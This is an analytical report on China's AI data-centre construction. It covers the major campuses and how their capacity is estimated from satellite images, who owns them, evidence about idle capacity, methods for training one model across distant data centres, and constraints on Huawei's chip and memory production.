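Wuhu, a city on the Yangtze upstream of Shanghai, is one of the ten building zones. Huawei Cloud opened a data centre there in June 2024, according to a Sina Technology report that Moomoo reposted. The city is now turning a 760-acre island of rice fields into a "data island" for Huawei and the three state carriers, according to Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which draws on the Financial Times. The servers are meant mainly to run inference for users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing. OODA Loop, a news digest, gives the $37 billion as the total investment by 15 companies that have built data centres in Wuhu, not the cost of the island alone.

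Smaller places near the coast are also building data centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan data centre. Its 15 EFLOPS would equal about 15,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit work. The town of Shatian in Dongguan, in the Greater Bay Area, plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a 9,000-acre computing park by 2030. Dongguan is in the hub region, but the planners chose Shaoguan, further inland, for construction.

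### The 100,000-card system in Zhengzhou

China's first 100,000-chip system made entirely from domestic parts is the Sugon 8000, also called the Dawning 8000, in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Zhengzhou is outside all eight hub regions. The supercomputer maker Sugon announced the system's completion on 10 July 2026, according to a press text in 中华网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026). The centre that houses it came online on 8 July, according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026), so MIIT's national total for the end of June probably excludes it. The press text names Hygon among the chip suppliers and says Sugon will build a second system of the same size with a Beijing research institute.

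The number of cards (circuit boards that each carry an AI accelerator) does not give the system's speed. One clue comes from an NDRC item of 9 August in 每经网's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力"一张网"加速成形* (2026), in which an engineer compared one second of its peak output to all of humanity calculating for 200 years. If 8 billion people each did one calculation a second, the result would be:

8 × 10^9 × 200 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^19

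That is 50 EFLOPS. If the engineer meant 16-bit speed, it equals about 50,000 H100s, and each card is about half as fast as an H100.

Although it is called an "AI supercluster", the system also runs weather forecasts, materials research and fluid simulations alongside model training and inference. It reached full use in its first week and handled an average of 150,000 jobs a day, according to *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), a People's Daily article published by Alwihda Info. Most of those jobs must have been small. By October, programmers had adapted more than 300 applications to the system, and just over 20 ran on all of it, according to Wang and Ma's *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026).

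The table separates what is running at the main sites from what companies or analysts expect.

| Site | Operating | Planned or projected | Owner and user | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW of IT power; about 123,000 H100-equivalents | 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027 | VNET is the landlord; ByteDance may own and use the chips | Ascend 910C (estimate) |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW; about 81,000 | 351 MW in early 2028 | Huawei, with various customers | Mostly Ascend 910C (estimate) |
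| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW; about 32,000 | No growth projected | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 (estimate) |
| Huawei, Wuhu | Open since June 2024; probably similar to Horinger | More data centres on the "data island" | Huawei | Unknown |
| Galaxy Campus, Ulanqab | First phase, since August 2026 | 2 GW | Envision, with outside customers | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | Possibly a smaller site | 1 GW, from unnamed sources | DeepSeek | Unknown |
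| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | Over 100,000 cards, since July 2026 | A second system of the same size | Part of the national supercomputing network; researchers and companies | Hygon and other Chinese chips |

### From cooling fans to chip counts

Most of the operating figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw.

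Epoch AI first looks for three features that set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. (In China the substation is often inside a building, with cables coming out.) It then counts the cooling units and fans and measures their size. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into the heat each unit can remove. The formula for power is:

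IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, on one building and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity.

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI first infers their type from a building's opening date and from estimates of who had bought which chips by then. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, and converts the result to H100-equivalents.

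At Horinger, Cottier and Bye found four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. They excluded the campus's North zone, where similar buildings have few cooling towers and probably hold ordinary servers. Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of rack space in use across the Horinger area, which gave about 216 megawatts. Excluding the building that had not yet started up, the figure is 170 megawatts. Sales records indicate about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of other equipment. Since a 910C equals about 0.76 H100s, the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

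A finished building may still be empty, so the analysts also look for signs of operation. They saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower at Horinger. In another image, they saw coloured traces around fans, which appear when fans are turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. At Zhangbei, snow in some of the fan openings in December 2025 suggested that those units were off, since warm air would have melted it. The evidence is weaker at the VNET campus, where Epoch AI assumes that each building opened three months after its structure was complete.

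The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* objects that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read satellite images. Cottier and Bye's description of the Horinger images partly answers this objection.

Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, although the errors Epoch AI has found in practice are smaller. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

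Estimates of chip numbers are less certain than estimates of power. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders cannot see which chips are in the racks, and the 76 percent occupancy rate is for the whole area, not Huawei's buildings specifically. The Chinese estimates rely mostly on images, company statements and the occasional local filing, whereas in the United States building and air-quality permits often provide a second source.

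The VNET figure may be too high. If each Ascend 910C equals 0.76 H100s, 123,000 H100-equivalents would take about 160,000 of them. Together with the chips at Horinger, that would be nearly 30 percent of the 907,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026, which is a large share for two campuses. VNET's site would also account for more than two-fifths of Inner Mongolia's AI computing, which Trivium China put at 277 EFLOPS in May. The tenant, probably ByteDance, may use other chips or have left some racks empty.

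Epoch AI's cost estimates deserve even less weight, because Epoch calculates them by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt. Its $8.4 billion estimate for the VNET campus is therefore not based on actual spending there.

### How centralised is the building?

The central government chose the hub regions, but it directly owns little of what has been built there. Everlyn and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked over 60 operators and found that the state carriers own a third of national capacity, down from more than half in the 2010s. The state's most direct share of the industry shrank while its planning became more ambitious.

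One company can own a data centre, another the chips in it and a third the model that runs on them. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of that space. It has more than a few landlords. GDS and VNET, the two with US listings, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 to 2026. Alibaba both rents space and owns campuses such as Zhangbei.

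State-owned and private companies also share projects. A data centre in southern China uses 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, but China Telecom owns and operates it, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba launches data center with 10,000 of its own chips*. VNET signed its Ulanqab agreement alongside the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, part of a motorway group owned by Shandong province. Other large projects are almost entirely commercial. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reported in September that the cloud company JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan a system of 100,000 domestic GPUs.

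Local governments compete for these projects by offering land and money. Wuhu pays up to 30 percent of the cost of AI chips, and Dongguan is promoting its computing park without waiting for a place on the national list of building zones. Sinocities therefore describes Eastern Data, Western Computing as a series of local projects within a national vision.

The computing is also not concentrated in one place. The VNET campus would hold around 6 percent of the country's AI computing and Horinger about 4 percent, measured against MIIT's total for June 2026, which equals about 2.2 million H100s. China chooses regions and sets targets centrally, but the building, ownership and use of the data centres are much less centralised.

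### Is the move west "fake"?

Irene and Nick's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, makes the sharpest criticism of the programme, arguing that most capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. It cites CAICT's ranking of provinces in 2025, which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu lead. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, in fourth and fifth place, are the only remote hub regions in the top ten, which does not include Gansu or Ningxia.

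Their explanation is economic. The NDRC justified moving data centres west partly on the grounds that electricity can make up 70 percent of their operating costs. For a large AI site, however, most of the money goes on chips and construction, and a ChinaTalk colleague estimates that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the total cost over three years. Skilled staff are also easier to find near big cities. A 2021 survey found that 87.5 percent of China's data-centre workers were in the north, east and south of the country.

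Irene and Nick are right about the slogan, but calling the programme fake goes too far, because the plan included hub regions around eastern cities from the start. Hebei's first place also counts partly in the programme's favour, since the province contains the Zhangjiakou zone and Alibaba's Zhangbei campus.

They also suggest that the western data centres mainly serve the sparse population around them, which doesn't fit Inner Mongolia, a region with less than 2 percent of China's people and, by Trivium China's figures, about 17 percent of its AI computing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) used public sources to map the largest groups of data centres and found them concentrated in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Two of the three biggest AI campuses that Cottier and Bye identified are in Inner Mongolia. A province can have some of the largest sites even if it ranks low in total capacity.

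Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users. Wang's company has a large stake in Ulanqab, but the sites fit his description fairly well, with training work at the VNET campus and inference planned for Wuhu. This split is nearly the reverse of the 2022 plan, which sent mainly storage and backups west. Ulanqab is also fairly close to Beijing for a "western" site, so companies there get cheap power with a signal delay of only about 4 milliseconds from the capital.

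### Are the data centres empty?

Reports of idle data centres were common in 2024 and 2025, and they had a real basis. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, companies rushed to stockpile chips and local officials to attract projects. Sixth Tone reported that over 500 new data-centre projects were announced at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, and described "now-silent facilities". TechSpot, summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reported that at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024 and that owners were trying to sell surplus chips but finding very few buyers. TechRadar, citing the same investigation, said Chinese publications had reported that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. In Zhengzhou, operators were giving away vouchers for free computing.

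The accounts overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent reports would. TechSpot and TechRadar rely on the same investigation, which reported 150 finished projects. These are probably the same projects that Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, counted as operating in late 2024. The 80 percent figure was an upper limit for new capacity, not a national average.

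Figures for idle capacity may refer to empty rack space or to underused machines. Science and Technology Daily reported both at an AI centre 20 kilometres outside a western city, a case that Irene and Nick cite as a warning. Machines filled less than half of the racks and ran at less than 30 percent of their capacity, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* found similar utilisation rates of 20 to 30 percent at some western centres, against an official goal of more than 60 percent.

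By 2026 demand had caught up with supply, at least for good AI capacity. The strongest evidence is Ulanqab's rising electricity use, because an empty building draws little power. Tom's Hardware reported that the developer Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions after launching its Kimi K3 model, saying it wanted to keep its computing for existing members. *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) quoted a senior executive at Moore Threads who said that computing was in short supply, though the company sells chips and so has reason to say this in most years.

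In SemiAnalysis's September 2026 report, Everlyn and colleagues make the broadest case that China's data centres are not empty. Besides ByteDance's large share, they cite 1.3 gigawatts of wholesale orders signed by GDS and VNET in the first half of the year, and customers filling AI data centres soon after completion. These orders and rentals are signs of demand more than of use, because a tenant can sign for a building that doesn't exist yet or rent one before getting the chips to put in it. SemiAnalysis sells its building-by-building data to companies instead of publishing it, so outsiders cannot easily check the occupancy figures.

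Everlyn and colleagues concede that vacancy is high and that landlords compete heavily on price. They say Chinese landlords built mostly for many small customers, which left a surplus of ordinary space and a shortage of space for AI. An old hall cannot take AI racks without new cooling and power lines. Buildings of the same shape can be very different, as the nearly bare roofs of Huawei's North zone at Horinger show. National vacancy can therefore be high even while AI campuses are full.

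China's next surplus could be of data-centre buildings without chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the developer Z.ai had powered up a 1-gigawatt data centre built on Chinese chips, at an undisclosed location. At Horinger's 1,500 watts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would take about 670,000 Ascends, and Huawei shipped only around 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025, so the site is unlikely to be close to full. Tom's Hardware also described plans for 39 data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but the completed example it cited, in Xinjiang, had the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s. Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, according to Trivium China, and most of those projects are not yet operating.

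## Can distant data centres work as one computer?

A national computing network could send each job whole to whichever data centre has room, or it could split one job, such as training a large model, across several data centres. China already has a national marketplace for whole jobs, although officials publish little about how much work passes through it. Chinese engineers have also split training runs between cities and lost only a few percent of the speed. But the best-documented tests used between 24 and 1,024 chips, while the system in Zhengzhou has more than 100,000 in one place.

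### Sending whole jobs to a site with room

A scheduling platform matches jobs to free chips. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, describes how one works. The customer submits a description of the job, including the chips, storage and software it needs. The platform discards sites with too few free chips, then those with too little storage, and finally those with slow network links. It offers the customer the remaining options, copies the data to the chosen site and places the job in that site's own queue.

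This requires every site to handle customer accounts, reports of free capacity, job submission and metering in a common format. Separate ownership makes this harder because each operator has its own queue and priority rules. The white paper addresses this partly with a table that matches ranks across sites, so "VIP 3" at one site counts the same as "Administrator" at another. The team also staged a case in which another user took the free chips after the platform had offered them to a customer but before the customer accepted. The customer's job could start only after the platform pushed out other work.

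Sites also need a common unit to compare prices. DataCanvas, a Chinese company that rents out AI computing, sells a unit modelled on the kilowatt-hour. Its chairman, Fang Lei, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that one unit is 312 × 10^12 operations a second for an hour and costs 18 yuan, or about $2.70. That speed is the 16-bit rating of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, so one unit is in effect an hour on an A100. An hour on an H100 would cost about 57 yuan by the same measure. Fang argued that most customers struggle to keep a rented chip more than 20 percent busy and would do better to pay for the computing they use. His company sells computing this way, but the argument is reasonable. The unit's weakness is that two chips with the same rating can take very different times to do the same job, depending on their memory and connections.

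Chips are also much less interchangeable than kilowatt-hours. A program written for Nvidia's software may need new libraries or partial rewriting before it runs on Huawei's. Zhou and colleagues' platform stores software packages for different chips and picks the matching one when a job starts, which works only if someone has already prepared and tested that package. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and incompatible software among the obstacles to connecting sites that no single operator controls.

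### The state's platform for spare capacity

In mid-2025 MIIT and the three state carriers were working on a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus computing power left by the building boom, according to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), which summarises Reuters. Chen Yili of the MIIT institute CAICT told a conference that users would "not need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer". But a year later Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, still listed weak coordination between different chips and a lack of scheduling protocols as major bottlenecks, according to China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan*.

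The platform has grown since then. By September 2026 its marketplace had more than 10,000 business users, over 200 service providers and more than 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The government had approved 17 regional nodes for connecting computing resources, and builders had completed more than 70 transmission corridors between the main hubs and other key regions. The number of jobs the platform has sent to another province would be a much better measure than these counts of customers, listings and cables, but China Daily doesn't give one. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most so-called scheduling platforms were online shops that introduced buyers to sellers but could not dispatch work. The national platform may have moved beyond that, but the published figures don't show whether it has.

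Progress on latency, the delay in sending data between two places, has been uneven. Eastern Data, Western Computing aimed for a maximum of 20 milliseconds by 2025. Many facilities had missed the target by that summer, especially in the remote west, according to a server company project manager quoted by w.media. Distance is part of the problem. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre. Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, is more than 3,000 kilometres from Shanghai, so a round trip between them takes at least 30 milliseconds, whatever equipment is used. The sites in Inner Mongolia are close enough to Beijing to meet the target easily.

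MIIT's newer target is to give 75 percent of metropolitan areas access to computing within 1 millisecond by 2028 (Yicai Global, 2026). Light can travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back in that time, so the target concerns data centres in or near the same city and will do little for Gansu.

Distance matters little for many jobs that run entirely at one site. A 30-millisecond delay makes no noticeable difference to a three-day training job, although copying the job's data to the site can take hours if the link is slow.

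### Why training needs constant exchange

Splitting a training run is harder because the chips depend on each other's results. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and reads different text. After each batch of text, every group calculates a small update to each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The groups then average their updates and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Without the averaging, the groups would produce different models, each trained on only part of the text.

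These updates are large. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes for each update:

10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 × 10^12 bits

Sending them over a link of one terabit (10^12 bits) a second takes 16 seconds. A distance of 2,000 kilometres between the sites adds only about a hundredth of a second. The link's capacity therefore matters far more than its length, at least for this kind of exchange.

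One terabit a second is also a generous assumption. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes links of 100 gigabits a second, a tenth as fast, between Qingyang in the Gansu hub and ten eastern cities. At that speed the exchange would take 160 seconds. Long links can also fall well short of their rated capacity, because the protocols used inside data centres perform badly when data is lost or feedback is slow. On a 1,000-kilometre test line between Nanjing and Beijing, engineers raised the speed from 25 to 96 gigabits a second by using switches that controlled congestion separately at each end.

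The table shows the share of time the chips would spend calculating if each training step took ten seconds and they waited during every exchange. Ten seconds is only an illustration, and good software can send some updates while the chips are still calculating.

| Link between sites | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 38% | 99.7% |
| 100 gigabits a second | 6% | 97% |

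### Exchanging less often

The right-hand column shows the idea behind DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then combine their changes into one model, and all of them resume training from it. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so combining them may produce a worse model than training in step would have. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tested the method across three supercomputers. With an exchange every 1,000 steps, communication added only 6 percent to the running time. But after 20,000 steps, the three-site model was much worse at predicting text it had not seen, with a perplexity of 34.7 compared with 28.2 for a model trained centrally (lower is better). If that run also exchanged every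 1,000 steps, the sites combined their work only 20 times.

This was one small model on three mismatched machines, so the loss could be much smaller for a trillion-parameter model on better-matched sites. Still, the paper concludes that the value of cross-site training today is "operational rather than competitive". A research group with time on three machines can use them together, but it would get a better model from one big machine.

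DiLoCo also doesn't allow a hundred small data centres to replace a big one, because every site needs enough chips to hold and train a full copy of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means a substantial cluster at each site.

### Splitting the model by layers

A model processes text through a series of layers, and engineers can put the early layers at one site and the later ones at another. The sites then send each other only the intermediate results for the text in progress, which are usually much smaller than a full set of updates. The arithmetic is the same as at a single site, so the quality of the model should not suffer.

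The drawback is that chips have to wait. The later layers have nothing to work on until results arrive from the earlier ones, and the corrections then have to travel back. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the wait by sending more small batches ahead, so that chips had other work while results were in transit. This takes extra memory, which limits how many batches can be sent ahead. The method was tested on models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centres, over 120 kilometres of fibre with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits a second. It cut the idle share of the chips' time by up to 79 percent compared with the usual schedule, but made each training step only about 9 percent faster.

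Engineers can also divide the work within a single layer, but chips must then exchange results during every layer's calculation. Dai and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for links between data centres and kept that traffic inside individual servers.

*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest well-documented Chinese test, in which China Telecom and Huawei used 1,024 chips in two data centres 120 kilometres apart and kept the loss of performance to 3 percent. This is good evidence that two neighbouring sites can train a model together. But 120 kilometres is roughly the distance from Beijing to Tianjin, which are in the same hub region, so the test is little guide to whether Gansu could be joined to Shanghai. Other Chinese groups have announced much longer links, including a 1,500-kilometre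 run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom. Zhou and colleagues complain that such announcements rarely come with details.

### The 98 percent claim

The most ambitious claim is that computing centres connected by the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single centre. The facility's director, Liu Yunjie, made the claim to Science and Technology Daily, as Gizmodo reported. According to the newspaper, the facility links 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometres of optical connections and passed its national acceptance review on 3 December 2025. It is mainly a research network on which engineers test new ways of moving data, although Gizmodo called it a "giant distributed AI computing pool".

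The demonstration at the launch was a file transfer. The facility moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope's research centre in Guizhou to a university in Wuhan in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). The average speed was:

72 × 10^12 × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 s ≈ 10^11 bits a second

That is 100 gigabits a second, the capacity that Tom's Hardware gives for one of the network's channels. Using all of that capacity over a long link is impressive. The figure of 699 days for the traditional internet assumes a connection of about 10 megabits a second, which is slow even for a home, so that comparison is less impressive.

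Liu also said that each round of training for a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 16 seconds on the facility. This figure may be the time for one exchange of updates, excluding calculation, rather than a measurement of training. At two bytes each, 100 billion updates come to 200 gigabytes, which would take exactly 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second.

The most likely origin of the 98 percent figure is a test in Zhou and colleagues' white paper, published four months before the launch. The paper's best result rounds to 98 percent, and Liu is affiliated with Purple Mountain Laboratories, which produced the paper. No published statement confirms the connection. The team used 24 Nvidia H20 chips to train a version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, enlarged to 101 billion parameters. They first ran it at one site and then split its layers between Qingyang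 and Hangzhou, connected by more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre.

| Test | Time per step at one site | Time per step across two | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 text sequences per step | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
| The same, sending data during calculation | 60.7 s | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
| 128 text sequences per step | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

The best result came from making each step longer. The two-site run with 128 sequences lost 4.4 seconds a step, slightly more than the 3.7 seconds in the test above it, but its steps took more than three times as long, so the loss was a smaller share of each one. Developers use large batches in practice, so this is a legitimate way to improve efficiency, but the improvement doesn't come from the network.

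The small scale is a bigger limitation. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed, so the 24 chips together were slower than four H100s. At that rate, training the model on ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take more than 30 years. Slow chips also make a network look better, because they spend longer calculating between transfers. Faster chips would need data sooner and might spend much more of their time waiting.

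The test also avoided the heaviest traffic, because it used only one copy of the model and the sites had no updates to average. If the enlarged model kept Mixtral's width of 4,096 numbers per token, the runs with 30 sequences sent about 4 gigabytes in each direction at every step. A full set of updates would have been about 200 gigabytes.

Zhou and colleagues' less favourable results are more useful for judging a national network. When they added other traffic to the link, a training step took 171 seconds instead of 68. Reserving capacity for the training run brought the time back down to 70 seconds. On a link of 400 megabits a second, a step took 185 seconds. Long-distance training therefore needs a fast connection with guaranteed capacity, which someone has to pay for even when no run is using it.

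The team also mixed chips from different makers by adding four cards from the Chinese designer Iluvatar to the 24 H20s. This increased the number of cards by 17 percent and output by 11 percent over the single-site run. Different makers' chips can therefore work together in one run, though on this evidence mixing them wastes part of the added hardware.

The 98 percent figure is a believable measurement of speed, but the technology's developers measured it themselves, on a very small run with favourable settings. It doesn't show that data centres in 40 cities could train a leading model nearly as efficiently as a single site.

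### Which work still needs one large site

A national network is best suited to jobs that fit inside one data centre and don't need an instant answer. These include much inference, many scientific calculations, and fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model to its own data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a job that needs a few dozen chips for three days, and argue that customers for such jobs care about price and speed and have no reason to care where the chips are. They also admit that many companies are reluctant to send their data to someone else's machines, which a faster network won't change.

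Reinforcement learning falls in between. A model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, so a second data centre can do it as long as it regularly receives the latest version of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement. When every chip at the second site fetched its own copy over the long link, each waited 7.8 seconds. When one pair of chips fetched a copy and passed it on locally, only that pair waited for the link, for 2.5 seconds. Developers can therefore move this part of training to spare chips elsewhere with little delay.

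The initial training of the largest models is still best done in one place, or in a few places close together. Even Zhou and colleagues, who promote pooling distant sites, say that developers of such models want all their chips in the same building if possible. If they have to split a run, they choose two or three sites in the same city with the same chips. Recent construction fits this view. Sugon had 60,000 processors working at its Zhengzhou site in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), and passed 100,000 there in July. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major Chinese computing vendor at a Shanghai exhibition that month showed "supernodes", which pack many chips into one tightly connected unit.

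Developers may eventually have to spread training across several sites. *CrossPipe* (2025) points to limits on local power and the difficulty of renting enough chips in one region. China also needs to combine more chips because each one is weaker, according to Liu and colleagues (2025). Large campuses that are already close together are the obvious places to start. Huawei's campus at Horinger and VNET's at Ulanqab are only about 130 kilometres apart, close to the distance in the China Telecom test, and together they have around 200,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates. Both probably use mostly the same Huawei chip. But they have different owners and customers, who would have to stop their other work to train one model together, and that may be a bigger obstacle than linking the campuses by fibre.

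## Can Chinese chips fill the data centres?

Chinese chipmakers can probably make enough AI accelerators to reach the 2030 capacity target, but only if their output grows by about 20 percent a year from its 2026 level. That growth depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, which Chinese factories have only recently begun to make in volume. China can get buildings and money more easily, but US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

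### From design to finished chip

Design is the least constrained stage. China has at least half a dozen companies designing AI accelerators, and Huawei and Cambricon are the strongest (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

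Most of these companies depend on one manufacturer, SMIC, for their advanced chips. SMIC cannot buy the newest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older equipment. This is slower and causes more faults. In its study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-produced process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the Taiwanese process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC also has little spare capacity, with its most advanced stable production lines running at more than 93 percent in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

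Not everything on a wafer works. A wafer holds many copies of a circuit, called dies, and a single defect can ruin one. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of these dies would work. A standard wafer has room for about 80, so it would produce around 14 working dies, enough for 7 chips. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each. About 35 percent of these would work, and a wafer has room for about 140, so it would produce around 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips.

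An Ascend 950 is about two-thirds as fast as a 910C, but on these numbers a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rates, and the true yields are probably better because chipmakers can often rescue a faulty die by switching off the damaged part. Even so, the calculation explains why Huawei would make its newer chip smaller.

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chip production. It consists of stacked memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of fine wires. A chatbot has to read much of its model from memory for every word it writes, so a processor with slow memory spends a lot of time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on this memory took effect around the start of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

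The shortage of fast memory has already affected what Huawei sells. The Ascend 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory, and Huawei intends it for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but less reading from memory. The 950DT uses the faster memory and is better suited to generating answers. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, with each chip's contribution in H100-equivalents calculated from its rated speed.

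| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | About 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | About 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | About 880,000 |

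Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units and more than two-fifths of the computing power. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors. The total is more certain because the Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

CXMT is the main Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis expects it to increase the number of wafers it starts for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT meets that forecast, the bottleneck could move back to SMIC.

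### How far behind is the Ascend?

Huawei's current chip has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap with Nvidia's current chips is much larger. The table uses Epoch AI's figures and compares speeds at 4 bits, a precision that newer chips support mainly for inference.

| Chip | Availability | 4-bit speed (10^15 operations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
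|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | Shipping | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | About 35 | 22 |

The Ascend looks more competitive per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs around $20,000 and a B300 around $40,000. Per dollar, the B300 would then provide 3.4 times as much computing power but only the same memory speed, which often matters more for answering users' queries.

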